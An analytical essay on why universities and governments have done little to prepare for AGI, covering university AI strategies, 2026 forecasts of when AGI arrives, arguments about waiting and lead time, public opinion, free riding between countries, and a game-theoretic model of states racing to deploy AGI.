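In *Rethinking the role of higher education in an AI-integrated world*, Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a small library of memos on AI in the classroom. The memos cover academic integrity, new forms of assessment, and the worry that students will use chatbots to avoid thinking. The provost of Toronto Metropolitan University says in University Affairs' *Universities must steer AI in the public interest* that her institution, like many others, has approached AI through strategies, task forces and committees.

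Richardson (2025), of Stockholm Business School, writes in *Universities risk irrelevance by failing to engage fully with AI* that few universities are exploring AI strategically and that faculty conversations focus on plagiarism and academic integrity. These are the opinions of a few insiders, not a survey, and all of them want universities to do more. But they work at different institutions in two countries and describe much the same thing.

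Even calls for a more ambitious university AI strategy often have little to do with AGI. Richardson sets aside what he calls more transformative agendas and recommends using AI to run admissions and finance, speed up literature reviews and adapt lessons to each student. Arizona State University's account of its own AI work describes systems that work together to personalise learning for large numbers of students. Universities could do all of this with existing technology, and it would leave them no better prepared for a machine that could do most of a professor's job.

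Some university leaders treat AI as more than a new teaching tool. *Universities After AI* (Luksha and Tazabek, 2026) collects essays that take this view, by leaders and scholars in countries including Kazakhstan, Bangladesh, Mexico and South Africa. The sector's press also discusses AGI, and a column in Inside Higher Ed considers the possibility that AGI could do half or more of all jobs better than people.

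Daley's own essay comes closer to a plan for AGI. He asks university leaders to imagine that by spring 2032 an AI system can do all the stages of research, from reading the literature and designing experiments to answering reviewers. A manufacturer that now asks a professor about a new materials process would ask its own AI system first. A government minister's staff would do the same when they needed a quick summary of the arguments about a treaty. Universities would lose much of the authority they get from scarce expertise.

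Daley thinks universities would still have some work that machines couldn't easily take over. They grant degrees that employers accept, shape students' judgement over several years, and can bring opposing groups together and take responsibility for advice. Daley admits that the scenario could be wrong. But thinking about it would take universities only some time, while waiting would leave them less time than they need to adapt if change comes sooner.

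This is a good argument for writing down the scenario and discussing it, but a weaker one for changes such as closing departments, which would be costly if the scenario never happened. Daley also works through only one date, 2032, so a university that took him seriously would still need to decide what to do if the scenario happened in 2045 instead.

A few groups of academics have tried this kind of exercise:

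- **Maastricht, March 2025.** Eijkenboom (2025), in *Rethinking Higher Education in an AGI World*, reports on an online workshop for academics from several faculties. They imagined an AGI that worked under human oversight, and expected fewer tutors, more coaches and more oral exams. Because the scenario assumed that people kept control, the workshop was about the future of universities and not about the worst risks.
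- **A slide presentation, May 2025.** James (2025) takes several scenarios for advanced AI and asks what they would mean for universities. In one of them, a large company launches a service it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim despite scepticism.
- **Toronto, 2025.** Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a meeting of researchers, policymakers and industry leaders at the University of Toronto. A legal scholar argued there that corporations and AI systems pose a similar problem, since society has to constrain both to act in the public interest.

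These exercises show that some academics are thinking explicitly about AGI. But a workshop can't commit a university to anything, and none of the three comes close to being a long-term strategy.

### Should universities lead?

Andrew Maynard, who works on the future of innovation at Arizona State University, thinks universities should do much more about AGI. The university's *Universities need to step up their AGI game* summarizes his argument that OpenAI head Sam Altman and others are pushing towards a future in which AI changes everything, so universities have to decide whether to lead or stand by while society adjusts. In *The future of being human*, Maynard (2025) accepts that the future is getting harder to predict, but says that people can still examine how AI challenges their assumptions and way of life, so uncertainty is no excuse for standing by.

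For the argument to work, universities must be able to offer something that companies and governments can't. In *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI*, Lawrence and Montgomery (2025) suggest that universities can bridge the gap between AI developers and the people who use AI systems or feel their effects. Daley's point about bringing opposing groups together is similar. Both depend on the public seeing universities as independent, which would be harder if universities relied on AI companies for tools, funding or ideas about what students need.

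Belic and Maheshwari, philosophers at Dutch universities, raise this worry among others in *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong* (2026), a reply to people who want to rebuild universities around the skills an AI economy will supposedly need. They don't discuss Maynard or AGI, but their argument is relevant here because it is the most developed case against overhauling universities in anticipation of AI.

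Belic and Maheshwari argue against reorganising universities to teach people to work alongside AI. They first argue that education has a broader purpose than employment, since students will also be citizens and voters, and the case for teaching them to think independently never depended on what employers would pay for it. They then argue that the overhaul would fail even as job training, because nobody knows whether AI will mostly help workers or replace them. It makes little sense to train people to work alongside AI if the industry intends to automate much of that work.

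The term "AI skills" is also ambiguous. If it means the ability to judge what an AI system produces, students first need knowledge and critical reasoning, which universities already teach. If it means skill with a particular product, employers can teach it better, and it may be useless in a year or two. Belic and Maheshwari therefore recommend courses in which students learn how AI systems work, when they fail and whose interests they serve. They think these courses would be enough for at least some disciplines.

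This is persuasive about the curriculum, and it mostly doesn't conflict with Maynard. A university could refuse to put chatbots in every course and still become a leader in AGI research. Teaching skills that last looks sensible whether AGI comes early, late or never. But their argument leaves out money. If AGI removed most of the graduate jobs that students pay to qualify for, a university could be right about the value of critical thinking and still lose its fee-paying students. Its leaders would need a plan for that beyond a better course in AI literacy.

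### Why universities move slowly

Some academics think the premise is wrong. Riemer and Peter (2026), for example, reject Altman's claim that AI has already reached a historic turning point in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. But several features of universities could slow down even academics who take AGI seriously, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these features than for others.

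**Departments organised by discipline.** Universities mostly hire and promote through departments, and AGI doesn't belong to any one of them. FHI grew larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Bostrom complained that the faculty's idea of hiring was to replace one teacher of ancient philosophy with another forty years later. He was caricaturing the other side of a dispute, but FHI did fit poorly in a philosophy faculty. The Maastricht and Toronto workshops show that universities organised this way can still do some work on AGI, and the spread of AGI papers into law and economics suggests the same. But this structure probably makes it harder to turn a workshop into permanent jobs.

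**Rewards for established questions.** Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), told Ough that the philosophy faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was ideas that could improve the world. A young academic who needs a permanent post has good reason to choose the papers. Bowerman's account is decent evidence about one faculty, but the claim that grant committees reject AGI proposals because they are unusual is conjecture. FHI's heavy reliance on philanthropists makes the claim plausible. However, the institute also had EU money for an early project on cognitive enhancement, so public funders were not closed to speculative subjects.

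Daley points out that universities decide slowly, through committees and long consultations, because academics won't accept decisions they had no part in. He considers the delay worth it in normal times, but dangerous if AI improves much faster than a university senate can make decisions. Mulgan (2026), in *As history shows, universities must adapt to a changing world*, adds that universities spend almost nothing on research into how they work. When money runs short, they hire consultants, who recommend mergers on flimsy evidence. Gonick, in *Higher Education Can’t Wait for the Future to Arrive*, also blames attitude, and thinks the biggest risk is that universities assume they are irreplaceable and can wait AI out. These are judgements by people who know universities well, but none of them has measured how much these habits delay planning.

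Universities have little access to frontier models and computing power, because training the most capable models is extremely expensive and companies control what outsiders can see of them. Robbins writes in *universities would prefer not to* that computer science departments have adapted by supplying trained researchers, evaluation methods and technology that others build on. Examples include Stanford's FlashAttention, which makes the calculations inside large language models more efficient, and Chatbot Arena, a public platform from Berkeley for comparing models. This fits the idea that universities no longer lead in building frontier systems, although Richardson says they are still involved in frontier discovery.

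A lack of computing power may have slowed academic work on AGI risk, but this is conjecture. A researcher testing whether a new model deceives its users may need access that only the developer can give. A lawyer studying liability for AGI needs neither that access nor much computing power, and the same is true of a vice-chancellor planning for falling enrolment, so a shortage of computing power doesn't justify having no plan.

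Universities have lost some AI safety researchers to companies. Jan Leike worked at FHI, then helped create the method of training language models on human ratings that developers now use for every major model. He later led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. FHI's closing statement lists leading AI laboratories first among the places that now pursue its questions. These examples don't establish a trend, and FHI's closure itself pushed some researchers out of Oxford. Their work hasn't necessarily suffered, since a laboratory can offer models and computing power that a philosophy faculty can't. But researchers who join an AI company gain a stake in its success, which makes it harder for universities to provide the independent advice that Maynard and Daley want from them.

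## Uncertain timing as a reason to wait

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. The US committee that considered it in 2016 thought it was too far off to affect policy yet, so timing explains some of the neglect. Whether it also justifies the neglect depends on how likely AGI is to come soon and how long institutions need to prepare.

### The case for waiting

AGI may be decades away, or may never come. Brookings published an essay making this case in July 2025. It argued that exponential growth can't go on forever in a finite system, that bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains, and that there was "still plenty of time" to work out how to control superintelligence. The essay quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". If he is right, a government agency set up today could spend twenty years preparing for a technology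 that still doesn't exist.

Early plans may also fit the wrong technology. Some researchers think AGI will need a return to systems that reason with explicit symbols, while others expect it to come from machines that learn by acting in the world. If either group is right, safeguards designed around today's language models could be mostly useless.

Waiting also gives officials time to learn from researchers, who in ten years may know which dangers are real and how to test for them. The same protection could then cost much less. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open "option value". It is largest when the decision is expensive and hard to reverse, and when better information is likely to arrive soon. On this view, a government that spends nothing on AGI in 2026 is keeping its money until it knows which protections to buy.

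This argument doesn't require anyone to be sure that AGI is far off. It only requires that waiting costs little.

### Forecasts in 2026

AGI forecasts cited in 2026 differ by decades. The earliest is in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, gives figures for the public forecasting website Metaculus and for AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers.

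| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | An AI system meets the site's criteria, which include robotics | Median around 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the institute's panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median of 2047 |
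| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median of 2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% chance by 2116 |

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AI could put millions of people out of work and still fail this test because it fell short in one occupation.

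The Metaculus test is easier in some ways. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the test leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas, so a system could pass it without being able to do most remote jobs.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is also conditional on development going as fast as technically possible, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) clarified in August. The November forecast similarly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slow development down, AGI could arrive much later without proving the forecasters wrong.

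Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. AI researchers gave a median date for the full automation of labour that was 69 years later than their median for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. The AI Impacts survey is also old by the standards of the field, and its median for outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, in 2022.

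A shared definition would not settle the timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the institute's earlier work with the same panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A government that trusted a single expert would therefore still face a wide range of dates.

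Forecasters also change their minds quickly. The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in early 2025. By February 2026, the group had moved its likely date for AGI later, to between 2029 and 2032 (Observer, *Revisiting the AGI Timeline*, 2026). It had checked its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Two months later, it moved its forecasts earlier again. In November, it concluded that an AI researcher better than any human would probably arrive in 2027. These forecasts aren't all about the same milestone, but a minister who planned around the group's dates would have rewritten the plan several times in two years.

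Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved towards earlier dates. In 2020, the Metaculus median was about 2070. Sarma and colleagues consider this general shift a fairly reliable signal, but they consider any particular date unreliable. This seems right, though forecasters read each other's work and could all be making the same mistake.

Some evidence also suggests that the slower forecasters have been too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

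### What 76% of researchers doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) uses this result to argue that policymakers should stop building policy around AGI.

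The survey result doesn't quite support Salvaggio's title. The researchers were judging whether scaling would work, and someone who thinks it will fail could still expect a new method to succeed within five years. He also cites the 77% who preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly, but that is a view about what researchers should do, not when AGI will come.

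The evidence has changed since July 2025, when Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. In November 2026 METR reported on eleven weeks of work with internal data at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still ran the research and mainly used AI as an assistant.

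METR's findings make the Brookings claim look out of date, but they don't refute the researchers in the AAAI survey. If the recent acceleration came from better research and not from faster scaling, the 76% may have been right that scaling alone wouldn't be enough, and AGI could still arrive soon.

The METR study also has serious limits. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. It also reports that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. An Anthropic co-founder, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could speed up other developers.

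This matters for the earliest forecast in the table, because Lifland and colleagues say the METR report is the biggest single reason they changed their minds. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from the report. This is evidence that AI is progressing faster than they expected, but also that their model was not very good.

### What "hypothetical" means

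People who call AGI hypothetical may mean that it might never come, that nobody knows when it will come, or that nothing like it has happened before, and each of these poses a different problem for planners.

The chance that AGI never arrives lowers the value of measures that only help if it does. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 20% chance that, by 2100, most panellists would not agree that AGI existed. Taken at face value, this makes such a measure worth about a fifth less, which is too small a loss to justify dropping it. Governments often prepare for events that may never happen, such as a war over Taiwan.

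Uncertainty about when an event will happen is different from doubt about whether it will. Seismologists are confident that a large earthquake will hit California, but they can't say in which year. The state enforces building codes anyway, because nobody can strengthen a building during the few seconds of warning.

The lack of precedent mostly affects how far anyone should trust the forecasts. AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it correctly. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. This is equally a reason to distrust a forecast of 2027 and an assurance that nothing will happen before 2050. The lack of precedent also means that officials have no successful plan to copy, which gives some support to the view that early plans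 will be wrong.

### Lead time

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a reason to wait only if officials can prepare in the time between a clear warning and its arrival. A government that needed six months to prepare and could count on a year's clear warning would lose nothing by waiting. But if the work takes eight years, it has to start eight years before a date nobody knows.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 45% chance AGI arrives by 2034 and a 60% chance it arrives by 2039. Suppose also that the institutions for dealing with it take eight years to build.

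- A government that starts in 2026 finishes in 2034, and has a 45% chance of being late.
- A government that starts in 2031 finishes in 2039, and has a 60% chance of being late.

In general, if F(t) is the probability that AGI has arrived by year t, a government that starts preparing in year s and needs L years will be late with probability F(s + L). Waiting another w years raises this to F(s + w + L). In the example, waiting five years adds 15 percentage points.

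Waiting could still be worthwhile if it made the work quicker. But a government that spent five years learning and started in 2031 would have to build in three years instead of eight to still finish in 2034. Better knowledge of AI might save some time, but much of the eight years would be spent passing laws, hiring staff and negotiating with other countries. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Knowing more about AI would probably not have made that process much faster.

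Forecasts of AGI differ. In a slow one, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI comes this century and a 25% chance that, if it does, it comes by 2039. Multiplying these gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039. So even on this forecast, a government that began an eight-year project in 2031 would have about a one in five chance of finishing after AGI arrived.

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, the same effort would probably be late whether it began in 2026 or 2031, and only much quicker measures would help. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the shortest credible timelines and recommend starting immediately with whatever officials can do quickly.

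The example simplifies by treating lateness as all or nothing. An agency that is half built when AGI arrives may still have useful staff and legal powers, and finishing an agency on time doesn't guarantee that it will work.

### Discounting

Economists usually count future costs and benefits for less than present ones, which may give some support to waiting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm in t years counts for 1/1.03^t of its size, or 74% for a harm in 10 years and 41% for one in 30 years. Someone who expects AGI in the 2050s could therefore reasonably give its dangers less than half the weight of the same dangers today, but a very large harm would still be very large after that reduction.

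The choice of discount rate matters a lot over 30 years. At 1% a year, a harm that far away would count for 74% as much as the same harm today, and at 7% for 13%. Discounting money, which can earn interest, is also easier to justify than treating a death in 2056 as less bad than a death in 2026.

Discounting also makes it cheaper to spend later. At 3%, government money spent in 2031 counts for 86% of the same sum spent in 2026, so waiting saves 14% of the cost. In the invented example, waiting also adds a 15% chance of being too late to prevent a harm that would come 8 to 13 years from now. After discounting, the expected loss from that added chance is about 11% of the harm. If the discount on the cost were the only benefit, waiting would therefore make sense only if the institutions cost more than about four-fifths of the harm they would prevent. Advocates of waiting need to rely on what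 officials would learn in the meantime.

### Acting without settling the date

One reply is to begin with "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whether AGI comes early, late or never. They were the main recommendation of a roundtable in the US Capitol in September 2025, which brought together about 80 people from government, universities, industry and national security institutions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), published in January, summarises the discussion and gives a list of options. The US government could:

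- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods
- build its own capacity to test AI systems
- run war games and write contingency plans, including for a loss of control
- set up trusted channels through which developers can report incidents
- create a central office for AI risk, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center
- coordinate more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain.

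Building the capacity to test AI systems is a good example of a no-regrets action, because governments already need to know whether these systems can break into computers. War games are cheap, but a new central office is harder to justify because it would cost more and might have little to do if AI progress stalled. No action is entirely free of regret, since the staff and money could have gone to something else.

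Participants broadly agreed that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for early planning. This is only partly true. Uncertainty leaves some chance of an early arrival, so it gives more reason to plan than being sure that AGI is decades away, but less than knowing that it will arrive in 2029. The roundtable may also have attracted people who were already worried. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, helped to convene it and paid for it.

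A government that takes only no-regrets actions may never get round to measures that matter only if AGI comes, such as a plan for what to do if a developer loses control of it. Supporters of no-regrets actions rarely mention this limit. The US committee left superintelligence out of policy in 2016 because the right near-term measures seemed almost the same whether or not concerns about it were justified.

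Sarma and colleagues go further in their RAND report. They say governments should ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive. They separate investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, from policies that make sense only on some timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, depend on AGI being close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it being further away. Officials should state their assumptions about timing openly and reconsider them as evidence comes in.

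They also suggest different triggers for different policies:

- **Security.** Governments should respond when developers show that a dangerous capability exists, not when the product goes on sale. A model that can help design a pathogen is already dangerous inside the company that built it. Here they advise officials to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- **Research and innovation.** Support should continue whatever the forecasts say, because training people and building computing infrastructure takes years, and stopping and restarting is expensive.
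- **Jobs.** Governments can wait for measurable effects on wages and employment before they pay out more support. But they have to build the system for paying it in advance, which takes years of legislation and administration.

This is a better answer than a general call to prepare, because it allows waiting where that does little harm. Electricity took decades to raise productivity across US manufacturing, so mass unemployment may come long after the first AGI, but a security disaster may come without such a delay. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the economic delay could be much shorter for AI, because it spreads through software.

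The triggers are less convincing. The report suggests that officials should reconsider longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. It later warns against treating such indicators as trip wires, since AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. The two positions are compatible, because officials can reconsider a plan without automatically carrying out a response. But somebody still has to decide that a threshold has been crossed and act on it while there is enough time left.

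The RAND report's authors disclose that language models wrote most of its text, while they directed the work and checked the facts and citations. Readers can judge the framework for themselves, so this is no reason to reject it, but the report synthesizes published work and provides no new evidence about timing.

### The costs of acting too early

Some early measures would do harm. Sarma and colleagues point out that large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than start-ups can, and that barriers to publishing models openly could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly written rules could also prevent people from using AI to defend against cyberattacks. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the research that was never done. And if any conceivable catastrophe justifies more preparation, there is no obvious point at which to stop spending.

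Early rules can also focus on the wrong thing. A government might regulate only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because computing power is easier to observe than a model's abilities. Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude, since computing power doesn't determine a model's abilities and developers may try to stay just below the limit. If METR is right that the recent acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, a government relying only on such a threshold could miss some of the most important changes.

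Acting on an early forecast could help make it come true. When officials announce that AGI is close, investors may spend more on it and rival governments may try to build it first. Salvaggio worries that politicians who expect AGI to solve problems such as climate change will put off decisions they could make now. Both risks are greater when a government announces a race to AGI than when it quietly hires people to test the technology.

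A government can keep most of these costs down by choosing measures it can reverse. It can close a testing programme or shelve a contingency plan fairly easily, and it can write an expiry date into a law so that legislators have to review it. It is much harder to undo a treaty, or to rebuild an industry that regulation has driven abroad. The case for waiting is strongest for measures that are hard to reverse, and weakest for war games and contingency plans, which cost little and are easy to change if AGI differs from what people expected.

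## Lack of awareness and weak incentives to act

Lack of awareness is a separate explanation for the neglect, because a minister who has never heard of AGI can't be waiting for better information about it. This explanation appeals to people who want governments to do more because the remedy is simply to tell officials about the risk. That was not enough in the United States, where a great many people had told the government by late 2026 and it still relied on voluntary commitments for the safety of the most capable models.

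### Kinds of unawareness

An official who seems unaware of AGI risk could be in any of these positions:

- **She has never heard of it.** A regional health manager may know AI only as software that reads scans. A short briefing would fix this.
- **She has heard of it but misunderstood it.** She may think that AGI means a better chatbot, or that a loss of control means robots with guns. Correcting this takes longer, and probably requires technical staff whom she trusts.
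- **She understands the argument and doesn't believe it.** More information may not change her mind, and she may be right.

Some officials understand the risk and believe it is real but still do nothing, because acting would lose them votes, money or an advantage over another country. A department's lack of an AGI plan is therefore poor evidence that its officials are unaware of the risk.

### Why climate change is easier to see

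The evidence for climate change includes carbon dioxide measurements taken at an observatory in Hawaii since 1958 and thermometer records that, for much of the world, go back to the nineteenth century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed the research since 1988. Because governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, ministers can't easily claim they weren't told about the findings.

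Governments have less direct evidence about the risks of AGI than about climate change or extreme poverty. Tests of AI systems measure what they can do, which is only indirect evidence of how much harm a more capable system would cause, and there are no past AGI disasters to study. The UN set up its scientific panel on AI only in 2025. Officials have to rely heavily on forecasts that differ by decades and on information from companies that profit from the technology.

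Good measurements made climate change hard to ignore, which probably explains some of the difference in attention between it and AGI. But they did not make it easy to act on. Global emissions kept rising for decades after 1988, even though governments had excellent evidence and kept endorsing it.

### What the public believes

There is some evidence from 2023 that people outside the field took AI risk seriously. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023), a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, gathered forecasts and survey results from the months after ChatGPT's release. He was studying how people perceived the risk, not how large it was.

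In July 2023, Metaculus users put the chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened at 41%, compared with 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for human-made climate change or geoengineering, and 3% for nanotechnology. (These add up to more than 100% because each was a separate question with different forecasters.) Before ChatGPT, the figure for AI had been between 20% and 30%. The figure for nuclear war changed much less, despite the war in Ukraine.

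Mandel also used a forecasting study in which 912 college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. AI experts put it at 3%. He concluded that experts and non-experts agree that AGI is a pressing existential risk.

That conclusion is too strong. College graduates don't represent the general public, and Metaculus forecasters probably follow technology more closely than most people. The superforecasters in the same study put the risk at 0.38%, about a fifth of the graduates' figure. A survey respondent who has never thought about extinction can also answer "2%", and Mandel accepts that it is unclear what the agreement is based on. The results suggest only that educated people in 2023 didn't find the idea absurd.

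By late 2026 the polls covered many more people. Two-thirds of voters in the November midterm elections said AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. He also reports that 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Respondents don't have to give anything up to choose safety over speed in a poll, so these results may overstate what they would sacrifice for it.

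People can also dislike AI without having heard of AGI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that large majorities of voters opposed new data centres in their communities. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed local data centres. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, and at least one of these people mainly wanted companies to develop and test AI properly before releasing it everywhere.

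### What ignorance can still explain

By 2021 several companies were openly saying that they were building AGI, and people who worried about the risk wondered why governments treated these companies like any other exciting technology firm. Warnings were easy to find, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller seven years earlier. One plausible explanation is that officials had heard the companies' claims but took them for marketing, which would mean that the problem was already disbelief more than ignorance. Other technology firms were promising to colonise Mars or replace national currencies, and officials had lost little by ignoring those plans.

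Lack of awareness explains even less of what happened in Washington in 2026. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying there is a one in four chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette and points out that the AI companies themselves are telling the government it could end human life.

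Legislators' statements give some idea of what they know. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes that both parties can find common ground "on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, talked in his victory speech about technology bosses who warn of human extinction. Senate Democrats had set up a working group on AI three years earlier and invited technology leaders from across the country to advise them. John Hickenlooper, another Democratic senator, told reporters in November that there still hadn't been enough progress and that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything".

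Senators had also been trying to write a bipartisan AI safety bill. In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether they could even introduce one before the election. These senators already knew about AI safety, so a lack of awareness does not explain the delay.

These senators' understanding of AGI is harder to judge. A senator who talks about catastrophic risk may be thinking of cyberattacks, in which case she could support sensible rules without knowing what to do about AGI. Ignorance is a much better explanation for inaction outside national capitals. School boards, hospital trusts, and perhaps even ministries in small countries that develop no advanced AI may have had no reason to think about AGI. 80,000 Hours expects that if a serious accident brought more politicians into the debate, the typical participant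 would know much less about AI than today's does.

### Short terms of office

Politicians can know about a risk and still gain little by reducing it. A programme that prevents a disaster in 2034 gives a senator nothing to show voters in 2028, and even in 2034 voters won't notice that a disaster was prevented. Hickenlooper told the two candidates for Senate leader that Democrats had "a two-year audition" before the next presidential election. He wants AI safety to be part of it, but safety measures won't help Democrats much in that election unless they have visible results by 2028.

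Short terms in office become a weaker explanation for inaction as AGI forecasts get shorter. When the White House thought AGI was at least decades away, almost all the benefits of preparing would have gone to later administrations. If the AI Futures Project is right about the chance of AGI before 2028, even a president who wants to protect only himself and his party should prepare now. Short terms can still explain inaction by officials who expect AGI in the 2040s.

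### Free riding

If one country makes AGI safer, every country benefits, but only that country pays. Suppose the world consists of five similar countries, and one of them spends $10 billion on a safety measure, such as longer testing before release, that prevents an expected $30 billion of harm. If all five share the benefit equally, the country that pays receives $6 billion and so loses $4 billion, although the world gains $20 billion.

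The table shows how one country fares, assuming that each country's measure adds the same benefit.

| | The other four all pay | None of the others pays |
|---|---|---|
| This country pays | 30 − 10 = 20 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| This country doesn't pay | 24 | 0 |

Each of the five countries is better off by 4 if it doesn't pay, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, each ends up with 0 when it could have had 20, even if they are all perfectly informed. They could agree that each will pay only if the rest do, so that each country is choosing between 20 and 0. But they would need a way to check that nobody was cheating.

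A country will pay for a safety measure alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost. One that receives a fifth of the total benefit should therefore pay $10 million for any measure that prevents more than $50 million of harm. People who rank AGI among the top priorities often think that the best safety measures are worth far more than five times their cost. If they are right, a large country should pay for those measures out of self-interest. Free riding is a decent explanation for a shortage of expensive safety measures, but a poor one for the lack of contingency plans, which cost little and mostly protect the country that writes them.

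US states also fit this explanation poorly. California, Colorado and New York all passed AI laws while Congress was still debating what to do. On this explanation, each state should have done less than the federal government, because a state receives a smaller share of the worldwide benefit than the whole country does.

### Rivalry and the "suicide region"

In the free-rider example, a country that pays for safety loses only money. If it also falls behind a rival, it has even less reason to be careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two states racing to deploy AGI. He finds conditions in which each would rather deploy first than let the other do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying. He calls these conditions the "suicide region".

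The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it works as intended.
- π is the probability that it does.
- D is the damage that each state suffers if it doesn't.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The state that deploys first can expect L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other state can expect F = SπV − (1 − π)D. Both include the same loss, (1 − π)D, because a catastrophe would hit both states whoever caused it. When a state compares going first with going second, it subtracts F from L and the catastrophe cancels out:

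L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

If S is below one half, a state does better by going first than second whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), regardless of D. But deploying AGI is worth the risk to the state that goes first only if L is above zero, which requires V to be above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). The suicide region lies between these two values of V and grows as D grows.

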